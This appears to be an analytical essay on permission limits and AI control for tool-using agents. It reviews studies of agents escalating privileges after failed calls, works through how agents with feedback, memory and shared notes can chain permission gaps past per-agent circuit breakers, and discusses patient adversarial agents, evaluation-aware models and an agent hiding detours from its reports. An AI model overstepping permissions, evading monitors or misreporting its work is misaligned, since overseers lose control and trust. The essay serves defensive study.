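The privilege labels reduced overreach, as Yang and colleagues defined it, by up to 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1% in Qwen3.5-397B. Labels about response time didn't reduce it in any model and clearly increased it in two, so the agents were responding to the content of the privilege labels. But this measure stops counting the use of stronger tools once the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though a second try would have succeeded. In DeepSeek-v3.2, early use of stronger tools fell by 12.9 points, but use after trying all the ordinary ones rose by 21.3, so the agent had mostly delayed the overreach.

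The next table counts the use of a stronger tool at any point.

| Model | Used a stronger tool, no additions | With labels | With labels and instruction | Finished without one, no additions | Finished without one, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 85.5% | 67.5% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
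| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Even with both additions, five of the eight models used a stronger tool in more than a third of scenarios. The cautious models gave up too easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and reported that it couldn't do the task. Llama's figures are low partly because it often called tools that didn't exist after an error, and so failed to do the work at all.

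Parkinson and colleagues also ran three of the models without introducing any errors. Qwen3-8B then used a stronger tool in only 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when the first calls failed, so most of its overreach was a reaction to the failed calls. The researchers recommend labels as a low-effort addition to enforcement but warn against relying on labels alone.

Training has a larger effect than labels. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing the task with ordinary tools and penalised them for escalating too early. This more than halved Qwen3-8B's rate of overreach, but the model still overreached in 27.0% of scenarios.

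Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks that it carried out in real but isolated software environments. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and making lasting changes. Each task had its own allowance for each kind, and the training penalised only the excess:

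excess = max(authority used − authority the task needs, 0)

Tu and Tu tested the model on 500 other tasks, which it attempted four or eight times each, for 2,896 attempts in all. The share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority or any other violation rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Most of this improvement came from the model getting better at the tasks. Successful attempts with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, which accounts for only about 4 of the 34 points. The result comes from the best of three training runs, and they chose that run using some of the same test tasks. On those tasks, the other two runs reached only about 86%.

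Training of this kind makes ordinary overreach rarer, which is useful when an operator can't narrow the permissions any further. But it works by changing what the model tends to do, and a permission limit is supposed to hold regardless. Tu and Tu say that this training does not replace permission gates and isolated environments.

### Working out permissions from the task

If agents can't be trusted to choose the minimum permissions, something else has to choose them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, independent researcher Noyan (2026) tested a way to do this automatically, using 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. The company has 15 possible permissions, each weighted 3, 2 or 1 according to risk, and an agent that holds all of them has 31 points.

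His design first sets a fixed limit on permissions for each department, as companies already do for employees. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The agent gets a permission only if the department's limit allows it and the model predicts that the task needs it. Further rules forbid dangerous combinations, such as reading the company database and sending requests to outside websites. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

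The department limits alone removed 27.9% of the 31 points. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, and the rules on combinations added nothing because the classifier never produced a combination they forbade. Noyan presents the difference as the reduction lost by granting access by role rather than by task. Companies accepted that loss because they could not reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions before the agent starts.

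The 84.4% includes permissions that the tasks needed. In the full system, 23% of the test tasks lost at least one needed permission. Noyan had committed in advance to two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and at least 90% of the granted permissions had to be ones the task needed. None of the settings he tried met both conditions.

### Does the agent's sophistication matter?

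Noyan argues that nobody can misuse a credential that isn't in the system, and that this is "independent from the agent's reasoning or evasion sophistication". He therefore expects his results to hold as agents become more capable.

If the agent can't reach any copy of the credential, and nothing else it can do has the same effect, then it can't do what the credential would have allowed, however clever it is. This follows from logic and needs no experiment. But whether both conditions hold depends on the particular company's systems, and a sophisticated agent is better at finding where they fail. For instance, the finance clerk uses the credential for the third ledger every day, so a copy exists that an agent might reach. Noyan accepts that an agent might get round the software that enforces the limits, but he didn't test how often this happens.

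The 84.4% figure is an empirical measure of how well a classifier predicts permissions from 100 descriptions of legitimate work. No agents carried out the tasks, so the test included no attempts to get past the limits and no comparison between more and less sophisticated agents. Noyan acknowledges that he tested every part of the system only on legitimate tasks, and he plans to test it on hostile ones.

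A more sophisticated agent could also influence which permissions the classifier grants. Noyan concedes that a manipulated task description would make it grant too much. His design partly protects against manipulation by the agent itself, because the classifier reads the description before the agent starts work. That protection is weaker when one agent writes the task for another, as happens in large jobs. In the 23% of tasks that lack a permission, someone has to grant it or the task fails. If the agent makes the request, a more persuasive agent will presumably be granted more.

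If someone manipulates the classifier completely, only the department limits and the rules on combinations are left. The rules then remove another 11.5% to 13.6% of the permitted access in three of the six departments. So the protection that doesn't depend on how anyone words a task is closer to 28% than to 84%. That is a much weaker result, though it would still be worthwhile if the 28% covered the company's most dangerous permissions.

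Capability may also weaken the premise that the task needs little access, because people give more capable agents bigger jobs. An agent that reconciles invoices needs to read three ledgers, whereas one that runs the finance department for a quarter needs most of the department's access.

### When the access a task needs is enough for harm

One objection to the argument is that even if the limits hold, an agent may be able to do harm without crossing them. For example, an agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money, so it can send money to the wrong supplier.

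In Noyan's figures, the average task kept 4.85 of the 31 points after the department limits and the classifier. Only 0.53 of those points came from permissions the task didn't need. As a rough estimate, then, nearly nine-tenths of the remaining risk came from access the agent needed, and no permission limit could remove it without stopping the work.

The usual reply is that much of this access seems necessary only because the permissions are crude. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools, limited to that project. A common type of GitHub token would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. Someone reportedly used planted instructions to make an agent with such a token publish its user's private material. A token limited to reading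 the one project would have prevented this. Noyan similarly found that a single permission, to read the database, accounted for 34% of the weighted excess that his classifier left. He concludes that splitting such permissions by data sensitivity would help more than a better classifier.

Permissions can also depend on the details of a request. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that, besides requiring a valid credential, software should check each action when the agent attempts it, to confirm that the person who set the task authorised that particular action. The invoice company, for example, could allow up to 40 payments a day, each to an approved supplier and for no more than €2,000.

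Whatever its motive, the agent can then misspend at most 40 × €2,000 = €80,000 a day. An honest agent that sometimes misreads an invoice will lose a small fraction of that. An agent that wants to hurt the company could send the full €80,000 to the wrong suppliers every day without having a payment refused, even with the boundary working as intended.

So the objection refutes the claim that permission limits make an agent safe, but not the claim that they cap the harm it can do. Whether the cap is low enough depends on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this is why they want other measures too. If payments were held for a day and someone checked them every morning, the company would lose much less.

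### When the limits are too tight

The other objection is that tight limits stop agents from doing their work. Noyan tried several thresholds for how confident the classifier had to be before it granted a permission. He also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, as the classifier. These are some of the results, before the department limits:

| Classifier and setting | Unneeded access left, in points per task | Tasks with every permission they need |
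|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier, strictest | 0.42 | 73% |
| Noyan's classifier, recommended | 0.53 | 79% |
| Noyan's classifier, loosest | 0.97 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, standard | 1.12 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 90% |

The setting in the last row is a poor tradeoff. Compared with the standard setting, it gives one more task in a hundred the permissions it needs but leaves more than twice as much unneeded access. With only 100 test tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

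*PRISM* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a different method, which removes tools from an agent and tests whether it can still complete the task. The method uses the results to build roles that have only the necessary tools, then assigns each new task to a role. It reduced the access in each role by 78.3%, and the "blast radius", a measure of how much damage a compromised agent could do, fell from 100% to 15.9%. The agents completed 78.2% of their tasks, though some of the failures may have been unrelated to permissions.

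A better classifier may not be enough, because some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. For example, an agent could find out when a meeting takes place by reading either a person's calendar or that person's email. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is less dangerous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services, and reports more than one minimal set for about 30% to 33% of the tasks on Microsoft's service but only 3.2% of those on Google's. Microsoft's risk scale doesn't always help with the choice, since it gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 of the service's functions and another that reaches 355.

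Noyan replies that the two kinds of error are not equally bad, because a missing permission delays a task but gives an attacker nothing to use. He therefore prefers a strict classifier for dangerous permissions and a lenient one for the rest. This seems right as long as people respond to a refusal by granting only the missing permission. People in a hurry often grant much more, and the agent then ends up with wider access than it would have had under a moderate limit.

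Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose making limits elastic to avoid this. An agent would start with very little access and could borrow more for a short time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing would use up a budget that refills slowly, and stronger permissions would use up more of it. Software outside the model would manage the budget, so the total extra access over any period would be limited however much the agent asked for. Like a withheld permission, this limit would hold whatever the agent wanted. But nobody has tested the proposal, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa leave open how well it would work.

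Refusals may also change the agent's behaviour. In the ToolPrivBench scenarios, many agents used stronger tools mainly after an error, and they might treat a false denial as another error. The errors in those scenarios were temporary and unrelated to permissions, so agents might react differently to an "access denied" message. If they react the same way, a limit that is too tight would give an ordinary invoice agent a reason to look for another way into the ledger.

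## How small gaps combine into a path

The invoice agent might reach the ledger another way, in several steps that each use access somebody granted for a good reason. An operator who reviews permissions one at a time can approve every step without noticing that together they lead to the ledger.

### Permission and authority

Suppose the invoice company has made five grants:

| Grant | Why it looks harmless |
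|---|---|
| The invoice agent may ask the report service for summaries | Summaries contain only totals |
| The report service may read all three ledgers | It compiles the monthly accounts |
| The report service may save reports in a shared folder | Managers collect them there |
| The filing agent may read the shared folder | It archives old reports |
| The filing agent may send messages to the invoice agent | It tells the invoice agent where documents are |

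None of these gaps on its own lets the invoice agent read the third ledger, but together they form a route. The invoice agent asks for more than totals, the report service saves a detailed report in the shared folder, and the filing agent passes it on. The route works only if the report service and the filing agent both do a little more than the company intended.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, from authority, which also covers what it can bring about through other programs. In its example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file but still lacks permission. His authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and talk to Bob, and on how she uses them. Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006),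 defined both terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions.

An operator can draw every permission as an arrow and look for a route from the ledger to the agent. If there is no route, the answer is a reliable "no", but a route only means "maybe", and the operator then has to examine how the programs along it behave. A report service whose code can only produce totals would turn the "maybe" into a "no". A "no" is harder to establish for the filing agent, because what a language model passes on depends on the text it reads.

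Miller and Shapiro think that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. They compare two file-copying programs. One receives the names of two files, so it must be able to open any file its user might name. The other receives two files that are already open and needs no other access. Both produce the same copy, but a fault in the first program could damage everything the user owns.

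A company that has checked every permission it granted therefore still doesn't know the cap on the harm its agent can do.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example of a program with too much authority. A company that sold time on shared computers had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write some optional output to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

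The user had used the compiler's permission instead of his own. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply to which file. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written. It became wrong when somebody granted the extra permission, and foreseeing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

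Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. He couldn't hand over one for the billing file because he didn't have one, so the compiler would not need to judge whether a file name looked suspicious.

The report service could be a confused deputy if it used its own access to the ledgers to answer whoever asked. An agent is more exposed, since it may read a manager's request, a supplier's document and another agent's message, then act on all of them with a single credential. Unlike the compiler, it may notice that something is wrong, but then the protection depends on the model's judgement again. Hardy doesn't say what the user wanted, and the compiler would have overwritten the billing file even if the user had typed its name by mistake.

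### Can software check the whole graph?

An operator may want to know whether the invoice agent could ever get access to the third ledger, given the company's permissions and the rules for changing them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that this kind of question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every system.

Harrison and colleagues modelled permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands check whether certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, rows or columns. For instance, the owner of a file can use a command to give somebody else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell where it wasn't before. Many leaks are intentional, so they recommend removing trusted users from the table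 before checking whether a right can leak.

Their proof uses the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. For any such machine, they showed how to build a permission system that imitates it. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the table, each symbol becomes a right, and each step becomes a command. A particular right then leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can tell for every permission system whether a right will leak. For at least one permission system, no algorithm even gives the right answer for every starting table.

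Despite this result, it may still be possible to prove a particular company's permissions safe. Harrison and colleagues say so, and Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the result. They say it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make safety undecidable, but designers can choose other rules.

Real computers also have room for only a finite number of objects, which makes the question decidable in principle. But even without commands that create objects, a general method would probably need time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. Harrison and colleagues found a method for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported an error in a proof about these simple systems, but the error doesn't affect the general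 undecidability proof.

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response. It fixes the rules in advance and draws the permissions as a graph, with labelled arrows for rights. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes four rules:

- A program with the "take" right over something can acquire any right it holds.
- A program with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the program itself holds.
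- A program can create something new and have rights over it.
- A program can give up its own rights.

Software can check whether a right could spread from one point to another, and the time this takes is proportional to the size of the graph. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder published a model that can be checked this quickly in the same year as the undecidability proof. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* later extended the model and used it to find security weaknesses in an existing computer system.

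Snyder also asked how many programs have to act before a right can spread, and called this number the "conspiracy". The number is more useful to an operator than knowing only that the right can spread, because a route that needs five programs to misbehave is less worrying than one that needs a single program, although five agents running on the same model might all make the same mistake. His definition of theft doesn't allow an owner to grant the stolen right to others, but it lets the owner help in other ways, since someone may have tricked it. A confused deputy could be such an owner.

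The take-grant model also lets programs create new programs and pass on rights while they work, as agents increasingly do. So these features alone don't make a system impossible to check. But the operator must keep the rules simple, and the check covers only the arrows in the graph. If nobody has recorded that the filing agent can message the invoice agent, the software will report that the third ledger is safe.

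### Narrow permissions spread over several agents

Reviewers usually look at each agent's permissions separately, so they miss routes like the one through the report service. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, therefore proposes a principle of least autonomy to complement least privilege. Under this principle, a reviewer would ask what an agent could bring about if its permissions were combined with those of every agent it can influence. For example, an agent that cannot read sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access to it.

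Parisel places a company's resources in a tree, like an organisation chart, and measures how far apart two of them are:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that increases with sensitivity. If F is 1.75, two resources in different branches of finance are about 0.055 apart, while one in finance and one in engineering are about 0.219 apart.

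He then draws an arrow from one agent to another if they can exchange messages, or if one can write something the other reads. He keeps only the arrows between agents whose permissions are far enough apart, using a threshold the company chooses. Following the remaining arrows shows what each agent could do directly or through others.

His worked example is an invented company with ten agents. One can write wire transfers and put approvals in a signing queue. Another reads that queue and a list of software due for release. Even counting their influence on each other, neither agent spans a distance of more than 0.219, well under the company's limit of 0.5 for a single agent. But approvals in the queue can unlock the release list, so together the two agents can do something the company wanted two independent parties to control. In another pair, the agent seeking a release also supplies the evidence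 that the approving agent reads.

The method would be useful for finding combinations that people should review, but Parisel has not tested it on a real company. The method ignores the order of events, and an arrow shows only that influence is possible. Its warnings can depend on tiny differences in the threshold. Parisel sets the threshold at 0.21875, which is exactly the value of both dangerous pairs. At 0.22, both arrows and the two warnings would disappear.

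The problem also arises with information. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A check for the complete code wouldn't flag either half. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. They think most companies can't currently confirm that such a limit exists.

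Ordinary agents do sometimes exceed a combined limit. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to share. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs, and in 0 of 60 when a guard tracked the total. An agent running on another model never exceeded it, so the permissions made the overreach possible but not inevitable. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) similarly describes agents that exceeded the scope of their delegated work without any adversary, and a monitor that missed the harm because an authorised action caused it.

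A running total works only if someone knows beforehand what to count together. No one at the invoice company would think to count a summary request, a saved report and a message about filing together.

### A path through three gaps

Suppose a path leads through three gaps and each try at a gap has a 1% chance of success. An agent that gets through by accident has to pass all three in the same attempt. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so it needs a million attempts on average.

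A searcher that notices when it has found a gap, and remembers it, can look for the three gaps one after the other. Each takes 100 tries on average, which makes 300 in all. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of finding each gap, then:

average tries for blind error = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

average tries for the searcher = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃

Blind error multiplies the difficulties, while the searcher only adds them. This makes a large difference to what the operator gains from improving the boundary:

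| Change to the boundary | Blind error | Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| None: three gaps at 1% each | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Every chance halved | 8,000,000 | 600 |
| A fourth gap needed, also at 1% | 100,000,000 | 400 |
| One gap cut to an eighth, the others unchanged | 8,000,000 | 1,000 |
| One gap closed completely | Never | Never |

A fourth barrier makes accidents a hundred times rarer but adds only a third to the searcher's work. Making one gap eight times harder to find reduces accidents as much as halving the chance of finding each of the three gaps, but it slows the searcher more.

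Closing one gap completely stops both kinds of agent if there is no other path. In the systems that Miller and Shapiro describe, two unconnected parts of a graph can never become connected, because nobody can introduce them. Their account leaves out covert channels, which leak information through side effects such as timing. A company would also have to be sure it had found every connection. Even so, removing a connection is better than making an agent slightly less likely to use it.

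### What the calculation assumes

The 1% is an illustration, and no one has measured it for a real company. The calculation also assumes that each try is independent, that the chances stay the same, that the gaps stay open, and that nobody stops the agent. It counts both a blind attempt at the whole path and the searcher's attempt at a single gap as one try, which is slightly unfair to the searcher. If the searcher could test all three gaps at once and keep whatever it found, it would need only about 183 tries.

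A real agent's attempts aren't independent. It may find later gaps faster if it learns from each failure, but it will never succeed by repeating the same failed request. The searcher's advantage also depends on three things that an operator can at least partly remove.

The searcher needs feedback. Suppose it can tell when it has found the first gap, but can't detect the other two until it gets through both at once. It then needs 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 tries. Uninformative error messages might have this effect, but they would also keep an honest agent from knowing which permission to ask for, as with the locked ledger.

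The agent also needs memory. A searcher that notices every success but has to start again from the first gap after any failure needs 1,010,100 tries, slightly more than the blind agent because its failures along the way count separately. Regularly changing credentials and resetting the environment has a similar effect. With a complete reset after every 50 tries, the average number of tries rises from 300 to about 3,600, and with one after every 10, to about 88,000. These figures support the short-lived credentials that Bengio and colleagues recommend, but only if the reset removes what the agent has gained. If the agent can read its old notes and the same gaps are still open, it can repeat the steps that worked.

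The searcher also needs persistence. An agent that gives up after 10 tries has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of finding the whole path, even with perfect feedback and memory. After 100 tries the chance is about 8%, and after 300 it is about 58%.

Even if blind error takes a million tries to find the path, a company whose agents make 10,000 blind attempts a day should still expect an accident about every 100 days. But an accident doesn't help the next agent find the path, whereas a searcher that has found it once can use it every day.

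### When agents share what they find

Now suppose 100 agents look for the same three gaps, each making one try per round. If they guess blindly, one of them gets through after about 10,000 rounds on average. If each uses its own feedback and memory but tells the others nothing, the fastest gets through after about 40 rounds. If they share every finding at the end of each round, they need about 5 rounds.

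A group that shares its findings makes around 470 tries, compared with 300 for a single searcher, because several agents may look for a gap that another has just found. But the group takes less time, and each agent needs less persistence. One agent may find only the first gap and stop, but another can start from there using its note.

This weakens limits that apply to each agent separately. A circuit breaker that stops an agent after 20 tries leaves it with about a 0.1% chance of finding the path. Fifteen such agents working separately have a combined chance of about 1.5%. If they take turns and leave one another notes, they share 300 tries and have a 58% chance, without any agent exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the operator would need to count tries across the group or stop the agents from sharing notes. Agents in the 2026 incidents did share what they found.

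None of the agents in this example has to be hostile. The notes could read like ordinary help between colleagues, such as "the report service can give you line items if you ask". An agent that finds such a note may not know that whoever wrote it had to get around a limit to do so.

### A resourceful agent can have all three

The formulas contain no term for malice, so an agent trying to get the invoice figures and one trying to ruin the company both need 300 tries on average if they search in the same way. The mistaken invoice agent is close to blind error, because it doesn't detect that it has found a gap and won't look for another. The persistent invoice agent is a searcher, because it gets feedback from tool results and error messages, has a record of earlier results as memory, and keeps going for six hours.

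Motive still affects how an agent searches. A resourceful agent will probably follow up only discoveries that seem to bring it closer to the figures. An adversarial agent may collect gaps before it has any use for them, and may avoid attempts that would give it away. But these differences don't give an adversarial agent any special ability to combine gaps.

Permission limits that contain a resourceful agent in a short test may therefore fail to contain it in a long job. A ToolPrivBench scenario allows five turns, so an agent making one try per turn would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all three gaps. The persistent invoice agent, making one try a minute for six hours, would have about a 70% chance after 360 tries.

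## Why a possible adversary changes what a clean record proves

Suppose the invoice agent has finished 3,000 short jobs without once using access it shouldn't have, and the company is considering that record before giving it a longer job. If the agent is resourceful but not adversarial, the record is a good reason to expect the same behavior on similar work. According to the AI-control view, the record gives the company little reason to trust an agent that might be adversarial, because such an agent could have produced it on purpose.

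### The AI-control argument

The argument runs as follows:

- Nobody can yet verify a model's motives.
- An adversarial agent chooses when to act against its overseers.
- Its good conduct until then is therefore little evidence of what it will do at the moment it chooses.
- Operators should therefore judge their safeguards by whether they would hold against an agent that is trying to defeat them.

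The premise about motives looks true at present, but Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal reason why tests of behaviour can't settle the matter. If an agent can pick up hints that it is being tested, a harmless agent and one that complies only during tests can produce the same distribution of results, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. Even inconclusive hints are enough, because the agent's behaviour can depend on any signal correlated with being tested.

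Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation but behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This proves that such models can exist, but because he trained the model to behave this way, it isn't evidence that models often develop this behavior by accident.

The premise about timing follows from the definition of an adversarial agent as one that adapts to its overseers' defences. The definition doesn't establish that any present model can adapt well. In the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, oversight had only weak and inconsistent effects on the models' behaviour.

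The last step also assumes that an adversary is likely enough, given the harm it could do, to be worth planning for. Redwood Research's standard accounts for the harm, because it applies to "unacceptably bad outcomes". If the worst an agent can do is misfile a receipt, the argument gives the agent's owner no reason to act.

The argument also doesn't show that permission limits fail against adversarial agents. If no route leads to the third ledger, the agent can't reach it, whatever its record. The record matters when the company uses it as a reason to widen the agent's access or as evidence that the boundary has no gaps. But uneventful jobs are weak evidence about gaps. In the three-gap calculation, an agent making blind errors needed a million attempts to find a path that a searcher found in 300. The company would learn more by paying a security team to spend a week trying to reach the ledger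 with the agent's credential, though that would only show what people of the team's skill can do in a week.

### What 3,000 clean runs can rule out

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

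(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the company can't rule out 1,000 failures in the next million runs. It would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one failure in a million. The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

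The calculation assumes that past and future runs are alike in every way that affects the failure rate. If the agent met a locked ledger in only 30 of its 3,000 jobs, then n is 30 for jobs of that kind, and the bound is about 10%. The other 2,970 jobs show that the agent behaves well when nothing blocks it.

The bound also assumes that the company would have noticed any failure. If its checks catch only half of failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If it relies on the agent's own reports, the secretive invoice agent will have a clean record however often it enters the third ledger, because it leaves its detours out of those reports.

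Both problems arise with resourceful agents, and the company can address them by deliberately locking more ledgers and comparing the reports with the logs. Locking more ledgers helps much less with an adversarial agent, because the agent chooses the conditions under which it will misbehave and the company doesn't know what it has chosen. The agent might wait for the week when the finance director is on leave, or for access to the payroll, and staged locks won't reproduce those conditions if nobody has thought of them.

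### Two agents with the same record

Suppose the finance director initially sees a 1% chance that the agent is a patient adversary, which will behave perfectly until a moment of its own choosing, and otherwise takes it to be harmless. Both kinds of agent would certainly produce 3,000 clean runs. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis:

P(clean record | harmless) / P(clean record | patient adversary) = 1/1 = 1

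The director updates the odds by multiplying them by this ratio. Because the ratio is 1, the suspicion should still be 1% after 3,000 clean runs, or after three million. Santos-Grueiro's result implies the same for any two agents that behave identically in every test.

Real adversaries would probably make mistakes. The next table shows how the director's 1% changes if an adversary has some chance of giving itself away in each run and a harmless agent never does anything suspicious.

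| Chance that the adversary gives itself away in a run | Chance that it completes 3,000 clean runs | Director's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 0.74% |
| None | 100% | 1% |

A clean record is therefore good evidence that an agent isn't a clumsy adversary, but it does almost nothing to rule out a careful one. Santos-Grueiro doesn't dismiss testing, since tests can find concrete failures and establish limits on an agent's behavior under the tested conditions, but this falls short of showing that the agent is safe.

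A perfect record can even be slight evidence of an adversary. Suppose a harmless but resourceful agent oversteps once in 3,000 runs on average, perhaps by picking the wrong search tool. Its chance of a clean record over 3,000 runs is only about 37%, whereas a patient adversary that never slips is certain to have one. After seeing a clean record, the director should therefore raise the probability that the agent is an adversary from 1% to about 2.7%. I would not read much into this for present models, but how much a clean record proves depends on how likely each kind of agent was to produce one.

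### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI system could seem aligned during evaluation and turn harmful once it had enough power. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to work on before and after release. They note that leading models have already shown some deception, that safety evaluations routinely test for it, and that advances in AI also make it easier to detect.

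Engineers learn mostly from failures, and a patient adversary causes none until its real attack. Banks have become good at catching fraud by learning from a huge number of clumsy thieves. Developers could learn the same way if clumsy deceptive models appeared long before skilled ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this, and their September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology argues that recent incidents support them, because "rogue" agents became widely known while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm.

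That is real evidence, but it has a selection bias, because an agent that hid successfully wouldn't be on a list of publicly known cases.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects that ordinary cybersecurity assumes that certain components, such as the spam filter, are not adversaries, that attackers have fewer resources than a state, and that the legal order will survive the attack. Intelligence agencies can't assume all this, so they secure their computers and also try to make sure that their own employees aren't working for the enemy. AI Futures Project thinks control suits the early period, when AI is close to human level, and could allow time to find better solutions. It also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

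The comparison is a good reason not to rely on security alone, but developers still need permission limits. AI Futures Project would rather avoid creating a hostile AI, but developers who can't verify an AI's motives can't tell whether they have avoided creating a hostile one. Intelligence agencies have the same problem with their staff, and they limit employees to the information they need partly because some spies pass every loyalty check.

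### Earning access in stages

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

Staged access should catch agents that are careless, impulsive or too literal. If a company promotes its agent after every 1,000 clean jobs, an agent that oversteps in 0.1% of jobs has about a 37% chance of each promotion and a 5% chance of earning three in a row. A patient adversary behaves well while it waits, so it earns all three, and the extra access from each promotion makes waiting worthwhile.

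Waiting has drawbacks for the adversary too. It must do useful work in the meantime, and the company may replace the model before the right moment comes. If the agent acts early, the limits at that stage cap the harm. Staged access therefore works well for limiting harm, even from an adversary, but it is a poor way to tell whether an agent is trustworthy.

It is also unclear how many organisations work this way. AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a practice that has mostly bypassed hospitals' procedures. That shows how quickly people come to rely on AI's advice, but an AI can advise a doctor without having access to the hospital's systems.

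Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved closer to their critics on this point. In the essay for AI as Normal Technology, they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. This especially weakens the argument from stages, because evaluation is supposed to be an early stage, and an agent with broad access during evaluation has that access before it has proved anything.

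### Means, motive and opportunity inside AI companies

How close current agents come to the patient adversary is partly an empirical question, which METR, a research organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, studied in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies themselves use those models.

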